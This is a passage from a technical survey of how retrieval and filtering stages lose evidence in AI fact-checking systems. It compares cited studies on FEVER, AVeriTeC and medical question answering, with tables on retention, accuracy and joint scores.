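A filter has to keep 98.3% of passages to preserve 95% of three-passage sets complete. Losses at separate stages also compound. If the search finds each passage with probability 0.95 and the filter then keeps it with probability 0.95, all three reach the judge only 74% of the time.

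Real losses are rarely independent. If the filter always dropped a claim's three passages together, 95% of sets would survive, compared with 85% if it never dropped more than one passage from the same claim. Alternative evidence helps much more than losing passages together. If the pool included the obituary that calls Mira "French-born", the Acme claim would keep at least one complete set with probability 0.993.

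Thorne and colleagues found that only 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence, so FEVER is an easy test of whether a filter keeps evidence sets intact. A builder whose claims usually need several passages should expect more broken sets than a FEVER result suggests, and should report recovery separately by the number of passages needed.

Software that answers questions about long chat histories has the same problem, which *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko, 2026) traces stage by stage. To answer whether someone behaves irresponsibly, for example, a model might need one message about health precautions and another about obligations at work. The test had 108 such questions, for which annotators had marked 327 messages as support. A set of messages counted as complete only if it included every marked message, which is stricter than accepting any one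 of several alternative sets.

They compared a standard search with one in which a language model splits the question into up to four requirements and searches for each.

| Stage | Marked messages present (of 327) | Complete sets (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search, best 60 candidates | 172 | 50 |
| Standard search, final ten messages | 114 | 36 |
| Search by requirement, everything found | 217 | 63 |
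| Search by requirement, best 120 candidates | 207 | 60 |
| Search by requirement, final ten messages | 124 | 38 |

The second search had ten more complete sets among its candidates, partly because it could keep twice as many. Only two of those ten remained complete after the final selection, which left 22 of the 60 sets incomplete. An ideal choice of ten messages would have kept all 60 complete, so the size limit didn't cause the loss. The usual method scores each message separately, so it can choose several messages about the same thing. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko had a language model choose messages that complement each other, but this kept only two more sets complete than scoring the same candidates separately.

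An automated grader rated 89% of the model's answers correct or partly correct when the evidence set was complete and 71% when it wasn't. Some of that difference may arise because easy questions also have evidence that is easy to find.

### The same claims with small and full stores

Pavlíček and colleagues provide the most detailed trace of evidence loss in fact-checking. They checked 293 claims, 100 each from FEVER and AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, against two kinds of store. The small stores held only evidence that the annotations pointed to. FEVER's had 46 passages, so a search that returned 40 covered most of it. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the FEVER datasets and 55 million passages from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Both tests used the same claims, packet limits and model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

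The table covers the simplest procedure, which runs one hybrid search per claim and uses a second model to rank the results. All rows except accuracy give numbers of claims.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with reference evidence | 66 | 62 | 100 |
| Small stores: complete in pool | 66 | 62 | 100 |
| Small stores: complete in packet | 65 | 62 | 99 |
| Small stores: accuracy | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
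| Full stores: complete in store | 66 | 62 | 39 |
| Full stores: complete in pool | 54 | 57 | 9 |
| Full stores: complete in packet | 54 | 55 | 6 |
| Full stores: accuracy | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

With the small stores, complete evidence reached the packet for 226 of 228 claims, but the system still gave wrong verdicts on 62. Only two of these errors followed a loss of evidence during selection, and four were technical failures. In the other 56 cases, the judge had a complete set, so there was no missing reference evidence for more searching to find. Some of the errors came from validation rules that overturned the judge.

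Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full stores, and errors on claims with reference evidence rose to 90. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted these errors by the point where reference evidence was first missing.

| Errors on claims with reference evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not in the pool | 0 | 28 |
| In the pool but dropped by selection | 2 | 3 |
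| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |

The fall from 99 AVeriTeC claims with a complete set of evidence to six doesn't measure how much evidence was lost as the store grew, because a complete set is defined differently in the small and full stores. In the small stores, it means all the annotators' written answers. In the full stores, it means at least one passage from every web page the annotators cited, and that passage may come from an irrelevant part of the page. Missing pages don't fully explain the lower accuracy, since accuracy fell by 33 points where the store held every cited page and by 25 where it lacked at least one.

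The Wikipedia results allow a fairer comparison. For FEVER, missing evidence explains little of the 19-point drop in accuracy between the small stores and the full store. Complete evidence reached the judge for 11 fewer claims in the full store, but the system got only one fewer of the 66 claims with reference evidence right. Almost all of the drop came from claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 24 of 34 to six. In the small stores, most of these claims had no material on their subject, so abstaining was easy. The full store supplied related pages, and the judge usually answered "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether the pages justified those answers.

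The selection step lost little valid evidence, but a strict filter could lose more. The packet had room for eight passages, far more than most FEVER claims need, and the selection step kept the best-ranked passages without deleting any for being doubtful.

### An agent that found evidence and left it out

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a tool agent, in which the language model decides what to search for, which results to read and which passages to put in the packet. With the full stores, the agent came across complete evidence for some claims but did not keep all of it.

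| Claims with complete evidence | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found during the agent's investigation | 48 | 50 | 9 |
| Kept in the agent's packet | 43 | 42 | 4 |
| Kept in the packet after a single search | 54 | 55 | 6 |

The agent lost valid evidence for 18 of 107 claims, about one in six, compared with five of 120 for the single search. Choosing passages at the end of an investigation is a form of filtering, even if the builder never added a filter. Measuring this loss requires saving everything the agent retrieved as well as the passages it chose.

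The problem barely showed in the accuracy scores. The agent scored four points above the single search on FEVER, six above on AVeriTeC and five below on FEVER 2.0, and chance could explain all three differences. A larger test on 714 other Wikipedia claims showed the problem more clearly. The agent's packets were complete for 48% of the claims with reference evidence, against 63% for the single search, but its accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. This was because it was right on 34 fewer of the claims with other labels but on 23 more of those labelled "not enough information", which offset much of the effect of its poorer evidence.

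### Better evidence without much better verdicts

Some benchmarks use a joint score that credits a decisive verdict only if it is right and the system also submits a complete evidence set. Joint scores can rank systems very differently from accuracy. In the 2018 competition that *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* describes, the seventh-place entry gave the right label for only 50% of claims but had a joint score of 43%, while the 22nd-place entry gave the right label for 57% and had a joint score of 23%.

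A joint score can rise because the verdicts improve, the evidence improves, or both. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, separated these two effects on 7,890 FEVEROUS claims. They used evidence from two published systems, DCUF and UnifEE, and averaged the results of four trained judges. Switching from DCUF's evidence to UnifEE's raised the joint score by 9.61 points but accuracy by only 1.96.

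To find out where the gain came from, Chen and Li saved the judges' answers with each source and scored both sets of answers against both sets of evidence.

| Answers based on | Scored with DCUF evidence | Scored with UnifEE evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Replacing only the submitted evidence adds 7.92 points, and then replacing the answers adds another 1.69. In the opposite order, the new answers add 0.53 points and the new evidence adds 9.08. In both orders, the new evidence accounts for at least four fifths of the gain.

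The judges' accuracy changed little even though UnifEE greatly raised the share of claims with complete evidence, from 43% to 55%. This may be partly because Chen and Li had trained the judges on DCUF's evidence, and the judges never output "not enough information". The accuracy of a judge that abstains when evidence is missing would probably change more.

The same calculation can measure a filter's effect. A builder can save the answers and evidence packets produced with and without the filter, then fill in the four cells for each set. If the filter lowers the joint score but accuracy stays the same, it is removing evidence that users need to check the verdict.

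The builder needs results for each claim, because averages can mislead. The joint score depends on whether the evidence improves for the same claims that the judge gets right. For the FEVEROUS judges, multiplying average accuracy by the average improvement in evidence predicts a gain of 8.07 points, close to the actual 7.92. Chen and Li also measured how much the gain from a better ranking of the evidence changed when a model could read more text. For Qwen3-8B on FEVER, the averages predicted a change of 0.11 points, but the actual change was 1.17.

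### Choosing a model by accuracy alone

Accuracy also poorly predicts which model cites evidence best. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave six systems whole contracts and asked whether each contract supported, contradicted or didn't mention a statement. The systems also had to quote the passages behind their answers.

The table has two measures of the quotations. Agreement with annotators is an F1 score, which is high only if a system cites most of the passages that the annotators marked and few others. The last column is the share of answers in which every quotation appears word for word in the contract. Both measures cover only the statements for which annotators marked evidence.

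| System | Accuracy | Agreement with annotators | All quotations exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verdicts and quotations | 79.7% | 0.556 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verdicts only | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the four models without extra training, but it gave the fewest exact quotations and agreed with the annotators no better than the untrained Qwen model. Gemma was less accurate but cited evidence best, so it would be the better choice for someone who had to review the contracts by checking the quotations.

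Training on bare verdicts, with no examples of quoting, also improved Qwen's quotations. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the model could already find evidence and that better verdicts gave it more occasions to quote it, since an answer of "not mentioned" comes with no quotation. They trained each version only once and used a single collection of contracts, so the ranking could change with repeated training or other documents. But accuracy and evidence quality need to be measured separately, even when a model sees the whole document with no search or filter.

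### When a deleted passage had a substitute

All these measures count only the annotators' evidence as valid. If the filter deletes a marked passage and keeps an unmarked one that establishes the same fact, the trace records a loss even though the judge still has evidence for that fact.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat a fact needed to answer a question. One question concerns the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The annotation points to a chart on page 7, but the figure, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions had a copy of the evidence that the annotation didn't mark. Such copies were much more common in financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements.

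Crediting only the marked location makes a system look worse than it is. For questions where another page held a copy of the evidence, this scoring understated by 13 to 24 percentage points how often four search methods ranked a valid page first. Across all the questions, most of which had no such copy, the difference was three to five points. A language model made the annotations, and two people who rechecked a sample found that it had missed some copies, so the true share of questions with a copy is probably higher.

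Copies also complicate tests that delete evidence to see whether a verdict depends on it. Yuan and colleagues hid the marked location from four models, then hid every known copy. When the evidence had copies and a model had first answered correctly, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but were no longer correct after the second. With only the first step, the models would have seemed to give these answers from memory, when they were reading the fact somewhere else.

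FEVER has the same gap. After the 2018 competition, volunteers and organisers examined evidence that the competing systems returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims that already had a decisive label, and 280 of these sets were single sentences. The organisers had favoured claims that many systems got wrong, so the rate of missing evidence in the whole dataset may differ.

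Reference evidence can also be too weak to support its label. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 annotated examples, most of the mistakes they found were correct labels with insufficient evidence. For such a claim, a trace would mark the evidence as complete even though it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The best check is to read a sample of the packets the trace marks as broken and a sample of those it marks as complete.

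### When "not enough information" is the wrong label

The examination of the 618 claims also found 87 labelled "not enough information" even though Wikipedia contained enough evidence to support 44 of them and refute 43. Only three "supported" or "refuted" labels were wrong, because it is much easier to overlook a relevant sentence in Wikipedia than to misread one that has been found.

In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) sampled 150 FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" for which their own system had found evidence, and asked two people whether that evidence was sufficient. At least one of them accepted it for over 70% of the claims, and the published agreement figures imply that both did for a little under half. The two often disagreed (Fleiss κ = 0.385, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the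 level expected by chance).

This doesn't mean that most of FEVER's "not enough information" labels are wrong. Kolli and colleagues chose claims for which their system had already found evidence, which came from the web and from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. FEVER's label means only that its 2017 copy of Wikipedia can't settle the claim, so the label can be right even when other sources do settle it. The 87 corrections from the competition are stronger evidence of labeling mistakes, because they are based on the Wikipedia text that FEVER uses.

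Wrong labels of this kind make strict filters look better than they are. Suppose the pool contains a valid passage that supports a claim, but the annotators missed it and chose "not enough information". A judge that reads the passage and answers "supported" is marked wrong. If a filter deletes the passage, the judge abstains, and this is scored as a corrected error. The retention rate doesn't reflect the deletion either, because nobody marked the passage as evidence.

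Builders can't recheck every label, but they can look where errors are most likely. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with the examples where at least one model disagrees with the human label, about 40% of the total. Language models assess whether the reasoning behind each verdict is complete and sound, and human annotators then separate wrong labels from ambiguous claims and model errors. A builder testing a filter could start with a shorter list, made up of claims labelled "not enough information" on which the filter changed a decisive verdict to an abstention. The builder could then read the passages the filter removed.

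## Filters that remove passages before the verdict

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still give a worse verdict because of the text around that evidence. Bernardelle and colleagues measured this effect on FEVEROUS, ClimateFEVER (a set of climate claims), and HOVER, whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put all the reference evidence for a claim into one block and placed it inside a Wikipedia article about llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested the block at 11 positions from the start of the text to the end.

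The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the five models tested, when the block was four fifths of the way through. The last two columns show the best and worst results across the four lengths.

| Dataset | Claim only | Evidence only | Buried evidence, best length | Buried evidence, worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| FEVEROUS | 62% | 82% | 83% | 70% |
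| ClimateFEVER | 83% | 84% | 65% | 44% |

On ClimateFEVER, the model scored 83% from memory, without any evidence, but did far worse when the evidence was buried in irrelevant text. Overlooking the evidence can't fully explain the drop, since the model could still have answered from memory. The irrelevant text seems to have caused errors on claims the model would otherwise have judged correctly.

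The same model, however, scored 83% to 84% on FEVEROUS at every length when the block came at the start. Qwen3-32B scored 82% on FEVEROUS with the block four fifths of the way through 16,000 tokens, the same as it scored with the evidence alone. A shorter packet therefore helps some judges much more than others. The lengths are realistic, since the 16,000 characters that Pavlíček and colleagues allow come to roughly 4,000 tokens.

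### When retrieved passages do harm

Adding text about llamas tests the effect of length, but a real search returns passages that are close to the subject and can mislead. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt and the same 63 AVeriTeC claims with different evidence. The model got 81.0% right from the claim alone, 38.1% with passages from a word-matching search, and 87.3% with the reference evidence. Accuracy varied less on 55 climate claims, at 69.1%, 60.0% and 70.9% respectively.

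These results support filtering, with qualifications. Deleting every retrieved passage would have raised accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by 43 points, and the reference evidence would have added only four more correct verdicts. But the model may have read about many of these claims in training, because fact-checking organisations had already published their findings. The scores also don't separate wrong verdicts from abstentions. If the search found nothing that settled a claim, abstaining was reasonable, and no filter could have supplied the missing evidence.

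Medical question answering has the same problem. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined the passages that a standard search returned for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used some of that material in its answer. When retrieved passages were added, GPT-4o's share of factual responses fell from 68% to 62%.

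The experts also listed the facts a good answer had to contain. When the passages lacked one of these facts, Llama-3.1-8B included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without any passages. So a filter that deletes the one useful passage and leaves the rest may do more harm than one that deletes them all.

### What each filter scores

Filters differ mainly in the question they ask about a passage, and that question determines which valid evidence they are likely to lose.

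| Filter | What it scores | What it removes | Valid evidence most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-off | How closely the text matches the claim | Text below a threshold or rank | Linking facts, such as the passage that places Alder in France |
| Entailment test | Whether the text implies the claim or answer | Text that doesn't imply it | Passages that settle the claim only in combination |
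| Relevance judgement | Whether a model labels the text useful | Text labelled irrelevant | Facts whose use depends on another passage |
| Truth judgement | Whether a model labels the text true | Text labelled untrue | Evidence that contradicts an error in the model's memory |
| Source, date or leak rule | Where or when the text appeared, or whether it states a verdict | Text that breaks the rule | Evidence available only in the excluded text |

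### Similarity cut-offs

The filters that need the least computation reuse search engine scores, such as the number of words a sentence shares with the claim. These scores suit simple claims, because a sentence that proves or disproves a simple claim usually has similar wording.

Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023) introduced a sentence filter called FILCO in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each FEVER claim in the training data, they took the top retrieved passage and picked the sentence whose words overlapped most with the claim, if its overlap score was above 0.5. They trained one model to make the same selection on new claims and another to give a verdict from the selected text. Accuracy on FEVER was 6.2 points higher with FLAN-T5 and 4.3 points higher with Llama 2 than when the models used the whole passage. A version that kept or dropped whole passages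 did less well. Across six tasks, FILCO shortened the input by 44% to 64%.

Only 57% of the FEVER claims had a top passage from an article that annotators had cited for that claim. FILCO improved results whether or not the passage was useful, so part of its benefit came from removing text that could only distract the judge. But Wang and colleagues had trained the judge on filtered text, so a judge without that training might gain less.

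A filter that keeps only one sentence suits FEVER, but on the Acme claim it would leave at most one of the three necessary passages. A looser cut-off does much less damage. Pavlíček and colleagues kept up to eight passages, and their filter removed necessary passages from few of the complete evidence sets.

Wang and colleagues warn that a sentence that overlaps heavily with a false claim may reinforce it. A strict similarity filter may keep a web page that spreads a rumour and delete one that corrects it, because the first will often repeat the rumour almost word for word, while the correction may use quite different words.

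One way around this is to score what a sentence does to the answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that compares the probability of the right output with and without the sentence:

score = P(right output | claim and sentence) / P(right output | claim)

If a judge gives "refuted" a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone and 0.8 after reading a sentence, and "refuted" is right, the sentence scores 0.8/0.4 = 2. A sentence can score well without sharing any words with the claim. But someone has to know the right answer to calculate the score, so it can only be used to label training data for a filter. Sentences are also scored one at a time, and the passage that places Alder in France may not help with the Acme verdict until the judge has also read that Mira was born in Alder.

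### Entailment tests

An entailment model can check whether a passage implies an answer, which is stricter than checking whether they share a topic. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, used such a test to decide when a question-answering model should ignore retrieved passages.

1. Llama-2-13B answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it.
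2. An entailment model estimates the probability that the passage implies the answer given with it.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it falls back on the answer from memory.

For questions that take several steps, every intermediate answer has to pass as well.

Without the test, adding the top Google result improved accuracy on three of five sets of questions and reduced it on the other two. With the test, retrieval never reduced accuracy, but the gains on the three sets that had improved were smaller. When Yoran and colleagues supplied random passages instead, the model without the test lost more than ten points on average, and the test prevented most of this loss.

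The gains shrank because the test, which Yoran and colleagues call "too strict", also discarded relevant passages. To find out why, they read 25 cases from each of two datasets in which the entailment score was low but the passage had led the model to the right answer. In about half of these cases, the passage did imply the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but the passage didn't directly imply it, perhaps because the model had combined the passage with something it already knew. These cases explain how the test loses useful passages but not how often, because Yoran and colleagues looked only at cases where something had gone wrong.

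A newer study, *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026), comes closer to measuring a retention rate. It ran entailment models on 2,036 "supported" verdicts that three small language models had given on FEVER and SciFact. The language models had read one reference sentence for each verdict, so a verdict counted as justified if the reference verdict was also "supported". Of the 2,036 verdicts, 1,550 were justified and 486 were not. One entailment model, DeBERTa, passed 79% of the justified verdicts and 5.6% of the others. The results varied with the dataset and the entailment model.

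| Entailment model | FEVER, justified verdicts passed | FEVER, unjustified verdicts passed | SciFact, justified verdicts passed | SciFact, unjustified verdicts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.2% | 6.0% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| MiniCheck | 68.9% | 3.4% | 54.8% | 15.9% |

As a filter, DeBERTa would discard about one in six valid pieces of supporting evidence on FEVER and four in ten on SciFact. The test conditions were favourable because the entailment models read full sentences that annotators had chosen, one per claim.

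Filtering is harder when the evidence is spread over several passages. None of the three Acme passages implies the claim alone, so an entailment test applied to each passage would delete all three. Yoran and colleagues avoid this by testing an answer against all the retrieved text together. A fact-checking filter must also keep passages that contradict the claim. If it keeps only those that imply the claim, it will remove all the evidence for a "refuted" verdict.

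Builders who can train the judge can teach it to ignore bad passages instead of removing them. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 questions with a mixture of useful, low-ranked and random passages. The trained model outperformed the entailment test on all three datasets used to compare them. Given random passages, it did about as well as a model they had trained to answer without passages.

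### Asking a model whether a passage is useful

A language model can also classify each passage as relevant or irrelevant. It can recognize paraphrases and use background knowledge, and it can be prompted to include indirect as well as direct evidence.

*BiDeV* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter of this kind with a step that rewrites the claim. GPT-3.5-turbo first looks for people or things that the claim describes without naming, and generates questions about them. A smaller model answers the questions from the evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo then puts the answers into the claim and splits it into simpler sub-claims. Before each question or sub-claim reaches the smaller model, the filter divides the evidence into paragraphs and drops those it classifies as irrelevant.

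For the Acme claim, the first step would replace "the founder of Acme" with "Mira", which makes the passage about Mira's birth plainly relevant. The filter could still remove the passage about Alder, because the sub-claim "Mira was born in France" doesn't mention Alder. The filter is supposed to keep text that could contribute indirectly, so it might keep this passage, but only if it detects the connection.

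With ten retrieved documents, BiDeV's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted") was 73.4 on HOVER claims that need two facts and 60.4 on those that need four. An earlier system, ProgramFC, scored 69.9 and 58.2. When Liu and colleagues retrieved more documents, ProgramFC improved and then got worse, while BiDeV kept improving. A filter should have this effect, but BiDeV also rewrites claims differently from ProgramFC. Removing the filter lowered BiDeV's scores, but removing the step that asks questions lowered them more. Liu and colleagues show the size of the filter's effect only in charts.

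The BiDeV paper doesn't report a retention rate either, although the data needed to calculate one were available. In one test, the system received only the evidence that annotators had marked, so every paragraph the filter dropped was reference evidence. Deng and colleagues found that such losses can be hidden when a judge answers from memory, but BiDeV's judge could not rely much on memory, scoring between 54 and 61 without evidence and between 70 and 92 with the reference evidence.

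BiDeV has no "not enough information" verdict, and it labels a claim as supported only if every sub-claim passes. If the filter deletes the evidence for one sub-claim, BiDeV can therefore label a true claim "refuted", which is worse for a user than an abstention.

### A filter trained by medical experts

Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' relevance labels. Its F1 score was 0.62, which combines retention with precision, the share of the kept passages that are relevant:

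F1 = 2 × precision × retention / (precision + retention)

Keeping every passage would have given an F1 of about 0.36, because only 21.8% were relevant, so the filter had clearly learned something. But very different filters can have the same F1. One that keeps 45% of the relevant passages and nothing else scores 0.62, and so does one that keeps all the relevant passages along with enough irrelevant ones to bring precision down to 45%. The first would badly impair the checking of claims that need several passages, while the second would never remove a passage they need. Because F1 doesn't distinguish between these filters, builders should ask what share of the relevant passages a filter retains.

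To measure the effect on answers, Kim and colleagues combined the filter with better search queries, which a model wrote after reasoning about the question. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with the same model answering without passages. The benchmarks contain 2,374 medical questions, and the clinical cases are 1,278 published diagnostic challenges.

| Model | Benchmarks, standard retrieval | Benchmarks, filter and better queries | Clinical cases, standard retrieval | Clinical cases, filter and better queries |
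|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The weakest model gained the most from combining the filter with better queries. For GPT-5.4, the combination mostly undid harm that retrieval had caused. All nine models in the study were more accurate with the combination than with standard retrieval, but the two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were no more accurate than with no passages. Separate tests on the Llama models showed that the filter and the better queries each contributed.

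In a smaller check of 27 clinical cases, the share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7% with the filter and new queries. The share of required facts that those passages covered rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. But the number of cases with no relevant passage also rose, from five to six. The filter may not have caused this, because the new queries could also misdirect the search. In one case, the model's first guess was a parvovirus infection, so it searched for that and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. Even with the filter, 36.3% of the passages the model cited in these cases were irrelevant.

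### Deleting sentences that the model considers untrue

False sentences can do more harm than irrelevant ones, so removing them seems more useful. But the filter must then separate true sentences from false ones before the system has checked anything.

The PAVE study, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested a method called TACS-LR, in which the model deletes the sentences it considers untrue and then judges the claim from the rest. It also tested a coarser filter, in which the model answers from the claim alone if it considers the evidence as a whole incorrect. The table gives the accuracy of both methods.

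| Model | Deleting sentences, accurate evidence | Deleting sentences, misleading evidence | All or nothing, accurate evidence | All or nothing, misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 44.6% | 67.0% | 55.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 53.0% | 39.5% | 38.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8% | 45.2% | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 37.2% | 10.3% | 27.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 34.6% | 28.6% | 61.2% | 54.9% |

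The table omits Phi-4 because its published results for sentence deletion are identical to Qwen3-32B's and don't match Phi-4's overall score, which suggests a copying error.

With sentence deletion, no model got above 54% accuracy even when the evidence was accurate, while guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. Accepting or rejecting the evidence as a whole worked better in both conditions for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama3-8B. But it was much worse than sentence deletion for Mistral-7B, and it lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy with accurate evidence by 14 points.

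The comparison reports accuracy but no retention rate, and it includes no unfiltered run on the same evidence, so it can't show how much the deletions reduced accuracy. The closest substitute is a prompt that includes all the evidence and warns the model that some of it may be wrong. With accurate evidence, Llama3-8B scored 60.0% on that prompt, 25 points higher than after deleting sentences, and GPT-4o-mini scored 59.9%, six points higher. But Gemini-2.5-flash scored only 21.9%, so the wording of a prompt can affect accuracy as much as deletion does.

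A filter that removes passages before the verdict is likely to do badly if the model can check them only against its memory, because it will tend to delete sentences that disagree with that memory. In the extreme case, the model repeats the verdict it would have given without any evidence, so the filter stops evidence from correcting wrong verdicts as well as from overturning right ones. Filtering makes more sense when the model can check a sentence against something else, such as a second source.

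### Excluding text by source, date or leaked verdict

Some filters apply a fixed rule about where a passage came from, when it appeared or whether it gives away the answer, regardless of what it says about the claim. Such rules are easy to explain to users. A builder can also easily measure how much evidence a rule loses, without running a judge, by applying it to the reference evidence and counting what it removes.

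A source rule might admit only sites that the builder trusts. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval from a combined collection improved the results of both Llama models on every type of question, but searching only Wikipedia, or only medical reference works, reduced accuracy on the published clinical cases. Restricting a search to respectable sources can therefore remove too much. For claims about what someone said, it may also remove the original post or video, which is often on a site that the builder would not otherwise trust.

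Date rules matter in testing because an article published after a claim may report the outcome of a fact-check, and a system that finds it can copy the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore designed AVeriTeC to avoid evidence from after the date of the claim. In a live system, the same rule would remove corrections and official figures that appeared later. A rule that removes old pages suits claims about the present but would remove records of a past event made at the time.

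A leak filter removes the verdict from an article but keeps the rest. The leak filter Shah applied to the fact-checking articles removed any sentence that named a verdict label, quoted a fact-checker's conclusion or strongly implied that the claim was true or false.

The last part of that instruction could remove valid evidence. Suppose a claim dates a photograph to 2023, and the article says that a newspaper printed it in 2015. That sentence states no verdict, but it strongly implies that the claim is false and is the best evidence in the article. Deleting it makes the test harder than intended, and the right verdict on the remaining text may be "not enough information" even though the reference verdict is still "refuted". A safer leak filter would remove stated conclusions and leave the facts behind them. In live use, there's usually no reason to remove a published fact-check, because finding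 out what others have established is part of the job.

### Splitting the claim before scoring the evidence

Systems that filter evidence for a long claim often split the claim first, as BiDeV does, then score each passage against one part. Dey and Collomosse show that much can go wrong when the parts lose their context.

In one study, models divided each claim into parts by asking who, what, when, where, why and how, ignoring any question that didn't apply. For each part, the model copied words from the evidence that supported or contradicted it. If the evidence covered all the parts and nothing contradicted them, the verdict was "supported". On FEVER, this method reduced Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 27.6 points compared with judging the whole claim directly.

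The proposed remedy, SIFT, adds a step in which the model compares the evidence with the whole claim again. The verdict changes to "supported" if the model can quote words that explicitly support the whole claim, and from "supported" to "refuted" if it can quote words that contradict the claim. SIFT revises verdicts and doesn't delete passages, but the problem it addresses can also affect a filter that scores passages against fragments of a claim.

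Dey and Collomosse also measure whether the quoted evidence justifies the verdict. Their Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP) uses the DeBERTa entailment model:

WSP = "supported" verdicts whose quoted evidence entails the claim / all "supported" verdicts

A verdict without a usable quotation counts as a failure. The table gives accuracy on FEVER, with WSP in brackets. Accuracy here depends only on telling "supported" from everything else, so confusing "refuted" with "not enough information" does not lower it.

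| Model | Whole claim | Split claim | Split claim with SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% (68.7%) | 64.6% (56.1%) | 84.5% (72.6%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7% (47.8%) | 69.0% (59.5%) | 74.7% (62.7%) |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7% (49.7%) | 61.1% (50.5%) | 78.7% (59.3%) |

SIFT recovered much of the lost accuracy, but none of the three models returned to its original accuracy. Across four datasets and three models, SIFT was less accurate than judging the whole claim in eight of 12 comparisons. In seven of those eight it had the higher WSP, so some of the correct verdicts it lost had relied on quotations that failed the entailment test. A builder whose users check the evidence might accept lower accuracy in exchange for higher WSP.

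WSP needs to be read alongside accuracy because a system can raise it by returning "supported" only when the evidence is obvious, which would turn many correct verdicts into abstentions. The entailment model also misses about a fifth of valid support even on clean reference sentences, so a low WSP doesn't prove that the verdicts lack evidence.

Splitting the claim also makes it more likely that evidence about two people will be mistaken for evidence about one. Suppose one page in the pool says that Mira founded Acme, and another says that a different Mira was born in Lyon. Each part of the claim now seems to have support. A filter that scores each page against its own sub-claim would keep both pages and might drop the page about the right Mira's birth, because that page mentions Alder and not France.

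The rigid list of questions seems to have caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Dey and Collomosse instead split each claim into as many separate facts as it contained, Gemma2-9B scored 93.3% on FEVER, higher than when it checked the whole claim, and Qwen3-4B scored 87.2%, only a point lower than when it did. Liu and colleagues found that splitting helped once they replaced pronouns and vague descriptions with names. With reference evidence, BiDeV scored 77.6 on two-fact HOVER claims, compared with 71.6 when it checked the rewritten claim without splitting it.

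## What a rule may reject when evidence is incomplete

Filters and searches leave some claims with evidence that neither supports nor contradicts them, so a builder has to decide whether a rule should reject these claims. A strict rule rejects any claim that lacks support, while a lenient rule rejects only claims that the evidence contradicts. Rejecting a claim here means treating it as false or dropping it for good, which goes further than the abstentions that the validation rules of Pavlíček and colleagues require.

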